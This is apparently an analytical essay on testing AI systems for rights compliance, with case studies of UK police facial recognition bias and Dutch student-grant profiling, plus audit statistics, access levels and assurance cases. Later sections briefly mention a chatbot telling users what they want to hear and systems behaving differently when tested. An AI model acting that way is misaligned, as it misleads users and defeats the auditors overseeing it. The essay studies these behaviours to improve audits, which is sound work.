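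Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, has since tested several systems. In 2023 it evaluated software for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The software returns a match only if the similarity between two faces exceeds a threshold. At the Metropolitan Police's setting of 0.6, it was less likely to recognise Black women, but ID Tech Wire reports that the difference wasn't statistically significant. There were no false matches at 0.64. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*, a scientist from the laboratory told MPs that the system showed bias against Black people at low thresholds, but that he believed the police did not use them.

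The software that police use to search the Police National Database for unidentified suspects had a more serious problem. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), made public in December 2025, tested it with photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody images, with roughly equal numbers from six groups. The table shows how often a search produced a false candidate when the person wasn't in the database. The last row shows how often the software found people who were in it.

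| Group | Threshold 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| **Everyone: false candidate** | **32.6%** | **2.7%** | **0.2%** | **0.0%** |
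| **Everyone: correct person found** | **99.8%** | **99.0%** | **97.4%** | **91.9%** |

Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so at 0.8 their true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. Even so, chance does not plausibly explain the difference between them and Black men. Testing by ethnicity alone would have given a rate of 5.5% for Black people and hidden most of the problem.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false candidates but produced a different disparity. The software then found 98% of the Asian people in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people.

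A false match mainly threatens people whose old custody photographs are in the database, because police may treat them as suspects. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if the people in search photographs had the same demographic mix as people arrested. Black women account for about 1% of arrests but would make up 9% of false candidates at a threshold of 0.7, while white men account for 69% of arrests and would make up 29% of false candidates. The real figures will differ because the police database, unlike the one assumed in the estimate, doesn't contain equal numbers of each group.

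The laboratory treats a system as equitable if its performance doesn't vary between groups, or if the variation isn't statistically significant or makes no practical difference to the people affected. Statistical significance is a poor standard for a small test. At a threshold of 0.85, Black women's rate was six times the average, but the laboratory considered the differences too small to be significant.

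The government's response has the same weakness. The Home Office said it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Without the threshold and the number of people in the test, nobody can tell whether the new software is fairer or the test was too small to reveal a gap.

Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for more than a year, and that forces had successfully argued against a measure to address it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) says that the data protection regulator learned of the bias only the week before the statement, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The force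 in *Bridges* had not checked for bias, whereas a force that knows about a disparity and keeps the same settings would have to show that it properly considered the disparity, and complaints about losing suspects would not be enough on their own.

One advantage of the tests is that they can be repeated. The police summary *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports that the laboratory's 2026 test of another product used the same method and dataset as in 2023, which makes it easier to compare products.

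### Dutch student grants

The Dutch student-grant audits used records of students whom a system had scored. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and from 2012 to 2023 the education agency DUO used a risk profile to find students who might be wrongly claiming it. The profile gave higher scores to students who were younger, in vocational education or living near their parents. Investigators then decided which students to check, and some checks included home visits.

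None of the three criteria was ethnicity, so the legal question was whether the profile discriminated indirectly. The consultancy PwC, commissioned by the education minister, concluded that the checks had indirectly discriminated against ethnic-minority students, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported. A later investigation found a larger disparity than expected. The profile was twice as likely to label students high-risk if they had a non-European migration background than if they were of Dutch descent, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). One reason was that students with a non-European migration background tended to live closer to their parents.

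Agencies often lack data on ethnicity, so *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tested a method that can work without it. The software groups people with similar characteristics and looks for groups that the audited system treats unusually. In an audit covering more than 250,000 students, it highlighted the disparities that investigators already knew about.

This was a favourable test because the auditors knew what they were looking for. With a new system, they would still have to find out which protected groups were overrepresented among the people it flagged. The paper presents the tool as a starting point for experts assessing possible discrimination.

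Court cases had already suggested a problem. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, students with a migration background brought 98% of the cases over reclaimed grants, and students won a quarter of the cases. The 98% also depends on whom investigators chose to visit and who went to court, so it doesn't measure the profile's bias. But it was a good reason to test the profile, which nobody had evaluated for years.

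The minister withdrew the profile, and the government apologised. DUO switched to selecting students at random. This also gives it a sample for testing any future profile, like the random sample in the Swedish case. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* (2024) reported that the government then faced demands to compensate the students.

### Access, thresholds and live results

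| Case | What auditors could use | Threshold set beforehand | Laboratory and live results | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Data from employers or software vendors | None in the law | No comparison required | Promises of better enforcement |
| Amsterdam | Model, code and totals supplied by the city | A metric, but no known numerical limit | Bias reversed in live use | City stopped the pilot |
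| British police database | Software, volunteers' photographs and custody images | Criteria in words, with no maximum gap | Live error rates not tested | Home Office bought new software |
| Dutch student grants | Records of students scored by the profile | None known | Live records only | Minister withdrew the profile |

None of these cases had a numerical limit that would have stopped the system automatically, so somebody had to decide how to respond to each result. In Amsterdam and at DUO, a politician with authority over the system had to defend it in public, and the city and DUO both stopped using their systems. British police forces had an operational reason to keep their software, and the public didn't know about the results. In New York, the employer that pays for an audit also decides how to respond to it, and applicants may never see a bad result.

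Better access to a system didn't always lead to more action. Lighthouse saw much more of Amsterdam's Smart Check than New York applicants see of hiring tools, but it published its analysis after Amsterdam had stopped the pilot. Lighthouse mainly explained what had gone wrong and found the bias against parents that the city had missed.

Amsterdam is the only one of the four with both laboratory and live results for the same model, and the two sets of results were in opposite directions. One case can't show how often that happens. Errors could be more or less common in live use than in the British test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while images from real investigations may not be. The police database holds more than 19 million custody photographs, over 100 times as many as the test, which gives the software more chances to find a false match. But officers review the candidates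 and may reject the wrong ones. To find out, forces could record the threshold, the candidates' sex and ethnicity, and the officers' decisions for a random sample of searches, then check which candidates were the wrong person.

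## Which parts of a right resist measurement?

Critics of rights testing raise objections that a better score wouldn't answer, as Amsterdam's advisory council did when it objected to screening every welfare applicant. They argue that legislators deliberately left some words vague, that public benefits are hard to weigh against private harms, that an average can't answer one person's complaint, and that some harms never appear in a system's data. Most of these arguments show limits on what a test can prove, but not that testing is useless.

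### Words that the law leaves open

A legal term has an open texture if nobody can list in advance all the cases it covers. Examples in the AI Act are the requirements for "appropriate" accuracy and for training data that is free of errors "to the best extent possible". The rules are deliberately open-ended, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). An accuracy of 95% might be appropriate for a model that sorts benefit claims into queues but not for one that stops payments. Setting a standard of 95% for both would settle a question the legislators left for later.

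IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* points out that product rules, such as the directive on toy safety, have relied on quantities that are easy to specify in advance, while the content of a right develops afterwards, as courts decide cases. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, conclude that standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge has to decide whether one has occurred. They still expect standards to encourage good practice.

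This is a strong argument against treating a pass as proof of compliance, but a weaker one against testing. Courts also turn vague words into firmer rules over time, and can revise those rules when they work badly in a new case. A published threshold could develop the same way if people could challenge it.

The AI Act gives courts few chances to interpret "appropriate". *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2025) compares the Act with the GDPR, under which a person can complain to an authority or sue, and a national court can then refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Act gives individuals very few rights apart from the right to an explanation, and no right to sue a provider. If fewer cases reach the Court, the standards bodies' interpretation of "appropriate" could go unchallenged for years. Some questions will still reach it. A Bulgarian court has asked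 whether the right to an explanation covers a phone company's automated invoices, and people can also sue under older laws.

### Where the arithmetic of proportionality stops

An interference with a right is proportionate if it is suitable for its aim, necessary, and balanced against the benefit. Test results can help with the first two conditions. For example, an invented benefits agency receives 50,000 claims a year. One claim in 20 contains an overpayment, worth €3,000 on average. The agency can investigate 2,000 claims and stops payments for six weeks while it does so. Its model selects 600 claims with an overpayment and 1,400 without one.

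| Option | Money recovered | People wrongly investigated | Their payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigations | €0 | 0 | Continue |
| 2,000 random checks | €300,000 | 1,900 | Stop for six weeks |
| Model | €1,800,000 | 1,400 | Stop for six weeks |
| Model, without stopping payments | €1,740,000 | 1,400 | Continue |

The model is suitable, since it recovers six times as much as random checks. Stopping payments is probably unnecessary, because the agency would recover 97% of the money without it. A court would only have to decide whether the remaining €60,000 matters.

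Suppose the agency agrees to keep paying people during investigations. It now recovers €1.74 million and wrongly investigates 1,400 people, so the break-even point is about €1,243 of harm per person. If a wrongful investigation does the equivalent of €500 of harm, the total is €700,000 and the model seems worth using, but at €2,000 the total is €2.8 million and it doesn't. The test can't determine the right amount, and a single amount would have to cover both someone who sends in a bank statement and someone whose home investigators visit. Courts put a value on distress when they award damages, but paying damages in advance doesn't entitle an agency to violate rights.

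The choice of baseline matters too. The model wrongly investigates 500 fewer people than random checks do, but some people may still be worse off under it, because it may put most of the burden on one group while random checks spread it evenly. The agency could also investigate fewer people, which gives another baseline for comparison.

Judges can still use the numbers to decide extreme cases. If the model recovered only €5,000 and 1,400 innocent people had to undergo home visits, no judge would need to put an exact value on the intrusion to reject the model. In closer cases, the judge has to give reasons for preferring one interest to the other. Ferrigno and colleagues favour a qualitative analysis here, and note that AI can affect dignity and autonomy, which are hard to quantify. Legal scholars also disagree about balancing itself. *The Practical and Theoretical Problems with 'balancing'*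 (2016) criticises how courts came to use it as their standard approach to privacy disputes.

Many of these decisions may never reach a judge. Deployers will send their fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) to market surveillance authorities, so Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, expect those authorities to do the balancing unless someone goes to court. The authorities' expertise will vary, so two countries could easily reach different conclusions from the same test results. Kaminski and Selbst report that Italy planned to appoint its cybersecurity agency, while Luxembourg and Malta chose their data protection authorities.

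### One person's claim

A 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities had $130,000 in funding from Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme. After a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm, her funding fell to $72,000, too little for her to stay in her family home. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) reports that a federal court agreed that this violated due process, partly because the contractor had given no "individualized rationale" for the result.

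If the contractor had proved that its algorithm set the right budget for 98% of people, the state would have learned something useful about its programme, but the woman still wouldn't have known whether she was among the other 2%. Rights belong to individuals, so correct decisions about other people can't make up for a wrong decision about her.

The court's reasoning was partly statistical, however. It found an "unacceptable risk" that people would wrongly lose benefits, and a risk of error is a property of a procedure applied to many people. A high error rate can therefore support one person's claim, even though a low one can't defeat it. Some legal tests avoid averages, such as the EDPB's test for anonymous models, which is based on the risk to each person in the training data.

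A good average test result doesn't excuse a system that does something the law prohibits outright. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain harmful uses of subliminal techniques, and the European Convention on Human Rights allows no exception to its ban on torture. A test may help establish whether a system violates such a ban, but a court won't weigh the violation against the system's benefits.

### Can there be a risk to a right?

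The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Malgieri and Santos, by contrast, describe the traditional rights-based approach as binary, because it considers whether someone has violated a right, not how much harm resulted. In remarks reported in COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt stresses the need to steer free from harm-approach*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt similarly argues that the Court of Justice looks for a violation and doesn't require proof of harm.

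Data protection law raised this problem first, when the proposed GDPR required organisations to assess "risks to the rights and freedoms" of people. Van Dijk, Gellert and Rommetveit (2016), in *A risk to a right?*, warn that merging risk and rights could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways. They also consider whether the assessment itself might endanger the rights to privacy and data protection. Gellert, Rommetveit and van Dijk (2014) argued in a conference paper that the result of an assessment would depend on who could define its questions.

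Suppose a hospital estimates that its model has a 1% chance of revealing any given patient's diagnosis. The low probability reduces the risk grade, and the hospital decides it can accept the remaining risk. The model then reveals one patient's diagnosis. The estimate may have been accurate, but that gives the patient no reason to accept the disclosure. If the hospital treats its earlier grade as a defence, the assessment has weakened the right it was supposed to protect.

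The AI Act allows providers to accept some remaining risk, an approach Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Mantelero sees this as a deliberate choice to tolerate some side effects in return for the benefits of innovation. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that combining product safety with fundamental rights can fail if regulators ignore the structural differences between them.

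The criticism is most convincing when an organisation uses a risk grade to excuse a violation that has already happened. Before launch there is no violation to find, so an assessor can only estimate what might go wrong. A regulator that refused to consider probabilities could act only after someone's rights had been violated. Kaminski and Selbst also note that the Act relies on other laws, such as the GDPR, for individual rights and remedies. A risk assessment is much easier to defend as an addition to those remedies than as a replacement for them.

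### Harms outside the model

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials used a model to help decide which families needed child welfare services. Katyal reports that parents felt dehumanised because the model reduced their family history to a number. Making the model more accurate or less biased wouldn't necessarily have changed how they felt.

Deterrence is even harder to see in a system's records. Someone who doesn't claim a benefit because they fear an investigation never appears in the agency's data, so the model's error rate could improve while people who need help stay away. Researchers can study deterrence by surveying eligible people or by comparing the number of claims in areas with and without the model. Interviews can reveal humiliation, which an audit of the model alone will also miss.

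*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes harms, which people experience, from impacts, which assessors construct as measurable substitutes. An environmental assessment, for instance, may measure pollutants in a river without measuring the illnesses they cause.

The main example Metcalf and colleagues use is the human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility in 2018. Critics had accused Facebook of playing a key role in the conflict in Myanmar, which forced 650,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh. The assessment followed the UN Guiding Principles and found effects on rights such as security and privacy. It described one impact as a risk that Facebook might not identify and remove accounts used to incite violence, but they say it didn't mention the refugee crisis. Facebook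 did remove accounts linked to the Myanmar military in response to both the assessment and public pressure.

Testing a finished system also presupposes that it should have been built. In the framework summarised in Reisman et al., *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, affected communities help decide where a public agency may use a system, or whether it should use one at all. Test results can inform that decision, but people may reasonably reject an accurate system because they want to deal with a person.

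### Who assesses, and who can demand changes

An assessment can measure the right things and still achieve little if nobody has the power to act on it. Metcalf and colleagues argue that accountability needs an outside body that can judge an organisation's account and demand changes. A company that commissions its own human rights assessment and decides how to respond is judging itself. They also warn of "legal endogeneity", Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh's term for how organisations come to define what compliance with a vague law means. For example, a firm might begin by assessing whether it discriminates and eventually treat a completed form as proof that it doesn't.

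*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) explains why this is difficult to prevent. Only the developer has the information and expertise to assess its system, so the law has to give it some discretion. But the developer also wants to make money and avoid liability, and a frank account of the system's faults could help someone sue. Selbst therefore doubts that assessments will soon make firms deal with social harms early in development. However, assessments can create records of tests and decisions that help regulators write better rules later, even if firms don't comply fully.

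The value of those records depends on who can see and use them. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) suggests that assessments could create procedural rights where courts don't currently recognise algorithmic harms. The public would need standing to sue, access to the documents and a way to contest the regulator's judgement. The FRIA falls well short of this. The public will see at most a summary, and Lasek-Markey and Hogan point out that the AI Act sets no explicit penalty for failing to complete a FRIA.

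### What imperfect tests can still expose

Measurement is still worthwhile despite these objections. Courts have compared selection rates in discrimination cases for decades without treating the figures as conclusive. A test can also provide strong evidence of a violation even if it could never certify compliance. If a test shows that an employer's software rejects equally qualified women far more often than men, for example, the employer has to explain why. A passing result covers only the groups and situations in the test.

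The Gender Shades project, led by Joy Buolamwini, shows how useful a narrow test can be. It found that facial recognition systems from major technology companies were less accurate on darker-skinned faces, and least accurate on the faces of darker-skinned women. Metcalf and colleagues describe a follow-up study in which the originally audited systems were significantly less biased than others the project hadn't audited. The audits exposed a fault that customers might otherwise have missed, though they didn't establish whether anyone should use facial recognition.

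Refusing to measure also favours whoever holds the data. Katyal warns that people can be subject to biased decisions without realising it, because they can't see how a system works. An organisation that never tests for bias can truthfully say it has no evidence of any. This is a good reason to require tests for harms that show up only across many decisions, though it doesn't mean the results can replace legal judgement.

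### When the metric becomes the target

Required tests are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people start trying to do well on it. A developer can improve a score by fixing the underlying problem or by changing only what the test detects.

This can happen without dishonesty. When Amsterdam reweighted its welfare model to meet its chosen fairness measure, the gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the bias against parents grew. The improved score was therefore poor evidence that the model had become fairer overall.

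A fixed limit can also be too lenient from the start. Metcalf and colleagues point to lead exposure, where levels that regulators once permitted turned out to affect children's cognition and behaviour. A company could meet the limit and still expose children to a harmful amount. Similarly, a provider could comply with a fairness standard that tolerated too large a gap between groups, and would then have little reason to reduce the gap.

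Regulators can make targets harder to exploit by testing systems on undisclosed groups and situations and changing these regularly. But results would then be harder to compare over time, and providers, who mainly want certainty according to Kaminski and Selbst, would know less about what they have to achieve. One compromise is to keep a fixed public test for comparisons and add a secret one that changes. If a system does much better on the public test, the regulator has reason to suspect that the developer has optimised for that test.

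## What counts as adequate evidence?

How much evidence is adequate depends on what someone intends to do with it. A possible gap between men and women in 200 test applications is enough reason for a developer to investigate, because a false alarm wastes only a few days' work. A regulator that fined a company based on the same figures could easily lose the appeal.

| Use | Question | Evidence needed |
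|---|---|---|
| Internal check | Is there a reason to look further? | A small test or a handful of complaints |
| Conformity file | Can the provider show how it met each requirement? | Test results and records, from design through to use |
| Regulator's finding | Did the organisation breach a duty? | Evidence that still holds after the organisation has answered it |
| Court claim | Has the party with the burden of proof met it? | In UK and US civil cases, enough to make the claim more likely than not |

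A conformity file is the evidence that the provider of a high-risk system assembles under the EU AI Act. Depending on the system, either the provider or an authorised outside organisation, called a notified body, checks conformity. Buscemi and colleagues point out that both procedures require verifiable evidence from every stage of the system's life.

### Who has to prove what

In both EU and US discrimination law, the burden of proof moves to the duty-holder once the claimant has shown apparent discrimination. The two systems differ on which side must address less discriminatory alternatives.

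| Stage | Burden in the EU | Burden in the US | What a test can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent discrimination | Claimant | Claimant | A gap between the right groups that chance is unlikely to explain |
| Justification | Duty-holder | Employer | How well the system predicts what the job requires |
| Alternatives | Duty-holder, as part of showing necessity | Claimant | Whether another model works as well with a smaller gap |

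An employer that has never looked for a less discriminatory model is therefore in a weaker position in the EU than in the US.

An inconclusive test counts against whichever party has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur make this point formally in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts by presuming either that the system complies or that it doesn't, and abandons this presumption, called the null hypothesis, only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

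Suppose a rule allows a gap of up to ten percentage points between two groups' selection rates. An auditor samples 200 people from each group and finds rates of 50% and 45%. The observed gap is five points, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps reasonably consistent with the data, runs from about −5 to 15. The auditor therefore can't tell whether the true gap is above or below ten points, so the system passes if the auditor presumes compliance and fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance. With 2,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would be about 2 to 8, and the system would pass under either presumption.

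The presumption also affects how much data a company wants to share. New York's hiring law requires enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but doesn't specify a null hypothesis. Cen and Alur argue that if auditors presume compliance, employers have an incentive to release as little data as possible. More fundamentally, the wording is flawed because a significant result can only reject a presumption. If a tool is fair and presumed to be so, more data will never produce a significant result in its favour.

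In a discrimination claim, the claimant has to produce the first evidence, which amounts to something like a presumption of compliance. Under the GDPR's accountability principle and the AI Act's conformity procedures, the organisation has to be able to demonstrate that it met its duties, which is closer to the opposite presumption. For the same system, a provider could therefore have too little data to satisfy an authority while a claimant has too little to start a case.

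### How many people a test needs

A test's power is the probability that it will detect a gap of a given size if the gap exists. For two equal groups with selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and an average rate of *p*, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power at the 5% significance level is:

*n* = [1.96√(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

An auditor needs about 388 people per group to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 40%. If one group makes up 2% of applicants, an employer needs about 19,400 applicants to include 388 members of that group. Comparing the group with all other applicants, instead of an equal number of them, reduces the requirement to about 198 members, which still takes 9,900 applicants.

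Most employers will never have that many applicants. With 1,000 applicants, only about 20 would belong to the group, and the test would detect the ten-point gap roughly one time in seven. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be almost no evidence that the gap is absent. Testing combinations of characteristics requires even more applicants. If half of the group are women, a test for those women needs nearly 20,000 applicants, even when they are compared with everyone else.

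Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a completely fair system at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, but the auditor then needs about 738 people per group instead of 388. An employer could also try several time periods and publish the one with the smallest gap. Auditors can guard against both problems by fixing the groups, the period and the metric before they see any results.

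When a group is small, several employers that use the same tool could combine their data, or one employer could combine several years of data if the tool hasn't changed much. An auditor could also test the tool with matched applications that differ only in the name, which doesn't require real applicants but misses most indirect discrimination. A report should at least give the confidence interval, so readers can see how large a gap the test might have missed. EU courts can also accept non-statistical evidence, which matters most to people whose group is too small to produce statistics.

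Tests that find no errors need the same caution. If a system makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about three divided by the number of trials, or 0.1%. At that rate, a benefits agency that makes a million decisions a year would make about 1,000 errors. If only 60 of the trials involved disabled applicants, the upper limit for them is about 5%. These limits hold only if the trials are independent. Three thousand small variations on 30 applications could provide little more information than 30 trials, for which the limit is nearly 10%.

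Statistical significance isn't the same as the civil standard of proof. If a regulator tests 1,000 hiring tools, 100 of which discriminate, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, it will correctly flag about 80 of the 100 but also flag about 45 of the 900 fair tools. Only 64% of the flagged tools discriminate, which is a good reason to investigate them but a poor basis for fines. If the regulator retests the flagged tools on fresh data, about 64 discriminatory tools and two fair ones will be flagged again, so about 97% of the remaining flags will be correct.

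### What each kind of access can establish

More data won't help if the auditor can't see the part of the system that the legal question concerns. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only enter inputs and see the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access provides information about how people developed and deployed the system. The table splits this last category in two because training data and deployment records are relevant to different legal questions.

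| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether the system treats matched applicants differently | The cause, and how the system handles inputs nobody tried |
| Model internals | Whether the model represents a person's sex or ethnicity, or has abilities that its usual answers conceal | How the organisation uses the model |
| Training data and development records | Where the data came from, what the developer was trying to achieve and which problems it knew about | How the finished model behaves |
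| Deployment records | What happened to real people, and how often staff overrode the system | Situations that haven't come up yet |

Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit. Training data can suggest a problem, for example if a group is missing from it, but developers can build very different models from the same data. Black-box access lets an auditor examine the model's own outputs and test situations that haven't arisen yet, without seeing any trade secrets. For New York's law, which concerns selection rates, they doubt that an auditor who knows the mix of applicants needs more than black-box access.

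Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than a system's outputs, because a system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can test. One of their examples is a chatbot that might tell users what they want to hear about politics. An auditor with black-box access can only look for answers that change with the user's views. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether they can detect those views in the model's internal representations. If they can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers to the user's views. It isn't conclusive, because the auditor's method may have missed the information, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are still imperfect.

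The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the access an auditor needs depends on the duty being tested. A hiring tool's outputs may be enough to show that it selects fewer women, but they can't show whether the developer knew about the gap, which could matter to a claim of intentional discrimination, or had a legal basis for using people's data. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, whose feed algorithm once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's researchers later found that posts that provoked angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who saw the design documents could have asked the company early on to justify that weight.

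Regulators often have less access to an AI system than the companies they oversee. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical white-box investigator is the company that owns the model. A business that uses another company's model has the logs and instructions but not the internals. A regulator investigating after an incident typically starts with only the outputs and depends on the model's owner for anything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside access to the most advanced models is often limited to black-box queries and remains at the developer's discretion.

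Developers reasonably worry that deeper access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do at nuclear plants, or run tests remotely without copying the model. Auditors could also write their tests on a mock version of the model and have them run on the real one. Lighthouse's tests in Amsterdam worked similarly.

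*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) adds that extra data or computing power might make an important audit possible even when a company refuses to give access to its model. This especially matters for discrimination audits, where an auditor may learn more from applicants' ethnicity and the decisions on their cases than from the model's parameters.

### Independence and repeatability

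An internal auditor works for the organisation under review, an external auditor works for a firm the organisation hires, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator or journalist, has no contract with the organisation. Most audits under New York's law are external, because the employer hires the auditor.

A published audit of a plagiarism detector from HackerRank, which sells coding tests to employers, shows what an auditor's independence can involve. The auditor, BABL AI, stated that its fee was unrelated to its conclusion. Its opinion covers bias testing that HackerRank presented, on data HackerRank obtained. BABL AI also disclosed that the sex and race labels were inferred because applicants hadn't reported their own. New York's rules don't allow inferred labels in an audit of past applicants, so BABL AI warned that the dataset probably counted as "test data" instead. These disclosures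 make the audit more useful, but a reader still has to rely on HackerRank's choice of data.

Financial auditing has stricter rules than AI auditing. According to Casper and colleagues, US law requires financial auditors to avoid conflicts of interest and follow common standards, and it gives public agencies the power to enforce both requirements. Similar rules for AI auditors would make a paid opinion more credible. But they wouldn't help if the company could still withhold important records, so auditors need both independence and access to those records.

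Others should be able to repeat a test, whoever runs it. The report should identify the version of the system, the inputs, the instructions, the settings, the formula used to calculate the result and any cases the tester left out. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so the tester should submit each request several times and report how much the answers vary. A second tester's figure may differ from the first, but by no more than chance would explain.

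### Updates, live use and behaviour under test

A test result applies only to the version tested. After an update, the most sensitive check is to run the same cases on the old and new versions and look at every decision that changed. This can reveal problems that don't show up in the overall refusal rate. For example, if an update changes 12 of 1,000 decisions, that rate will barely move, even if ten of the changes are new refusals of disabled applicants.

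A system's error rate can also change when it is used on a different population. Suppose a benefits model makes errors in 2% of cases with complete files and 10% of cases with gaps in them. If one test case in ten has gaps, the measured error rate is 2.8%. If the agency then uses the same model in a district where four files in ten have gaps, the rate will be 5.2%. To predict this increase, a tester needs separate error rates for each kind of file, not just the average. New York's rules create a similar risk because they sometimes let an employer rely on an audit of data from other employers, whose applicants may be very different.

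A system can also behave differently because someone is testing it. Developers might tune it to a known test, as Goodhart's law would suggest, or fit it to the test by accident when test questions end up in its training data. Prandi and colleagues note that OpenAI included data from two mathematics benchmarks in GPT-4's training, so its high scores partly reflected practice on similar material. A language model may also respond to signs that a request is artificial, such as an unusually tidy CV.

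This is a strong argument for monitoring systems in use, where the cases are real and nobody knows in advance which ones a reviewer will check. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the related point that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. An agency could have independent reviewers examine a random sample of decisions each month. If a system had a 2% error rate before launch and reviewers find 25 errors in 500 live cases, or 5%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agency would then have to find out whether the applicants, the software or the original test was responsible.

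Monitoring can't replace testing before launch, because it finds an error only after someone has suffered it. For a system that can stop a family's income, an agency needs to do both.

### Writing an assurance case

Organisations often keep this evidence in separate files, which makes it hard to see whether it demonstrates compliance as a whole. An assurance case is a written argument that connects a claim to its supporting evidence and states the assumptions linking them. Engineers have long used assurance cases to argue that a nuclear plant or an aircraft system is safe enough to operate. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly describes audits as weighing evidence against a specific claim, a defined scope and stated criteria.

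A hypothetical employer has a duty not to discriminate indirectly against women, and it uses a model to choose whom to interview for one type of job. Last year 3,000 women and 3,000 men applied, and the model selected 29% of the women and 31% of the men. The employer's main claim is that the model doesn't put women at an unjustified disadvantage.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
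|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison includes the right people | Records of all 6,000 applicants | The advertising reached women and men fairly | Proof that the employer showed the advertisement mainly to men |
| Any disadvantage is small | A gap of two points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 4.3 | A court would accept a gap below five points | A ruling that treats a smaller gap as a particular disadvantage |
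| The employer can justify any remaining gap | A study linking the model's scores to job performance, and a search that found no equally good model with a smaller gap | The performance ratings are fair | Evidence that managers rated women too low |
| The results still apply | Version records and monthly checks of live decisions | Applicants this year resemble last year's | An update, or a gap that grows in the monthly checks |

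The table shows two weaknesses in the argument. The sample is large enough for the employer to rule out a gap above five points with reasonable confidence, but no statute or court has set five points as the limit. A larger sample wouldn't fix that, so the employer needs a lawyer to defend the limit or a stronger justification for the gap. The case also covers only sex. Someone claiming that the model disadvantaged older women would need a different comparison, and the employer would need a separate argument to answer that claim.

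An assurance case can mislead because the organisation that writes it usually knows the conclusion it wants. It may list the evidence in its favour and describe a doubtful point as an assumption. The last column offers some protection against this, especially if a critic from outside the team fills it in. The employer should also decide in advance what it will do if one of those events happens, such as suspending the model while it investigates.

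### Laws that give weight to testing

Some laws, such as the AI Act with its presumption of conformity, specify how a court should treat this kind of evidence. California goes further than most places by making the quality of an employer's testing part of a discrimination case.

California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025. According to Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025), evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant both to a claim and to any available defence. A court can consider how good, effective, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. An old test could therefore be weak evidence after a major update, and an employer that tested only for sex bias would have weak evidence in a case about race.

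CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* confirms that the rules don't require testing. But an employer that does none gives the claimant an argument, and a Bloomberg Government headline called this a "backdoor" mandate for audits. The rules therefore reduce the advantage of not looking for bias, although an employer that finds a serious gap and does nothing may be in the worst position.

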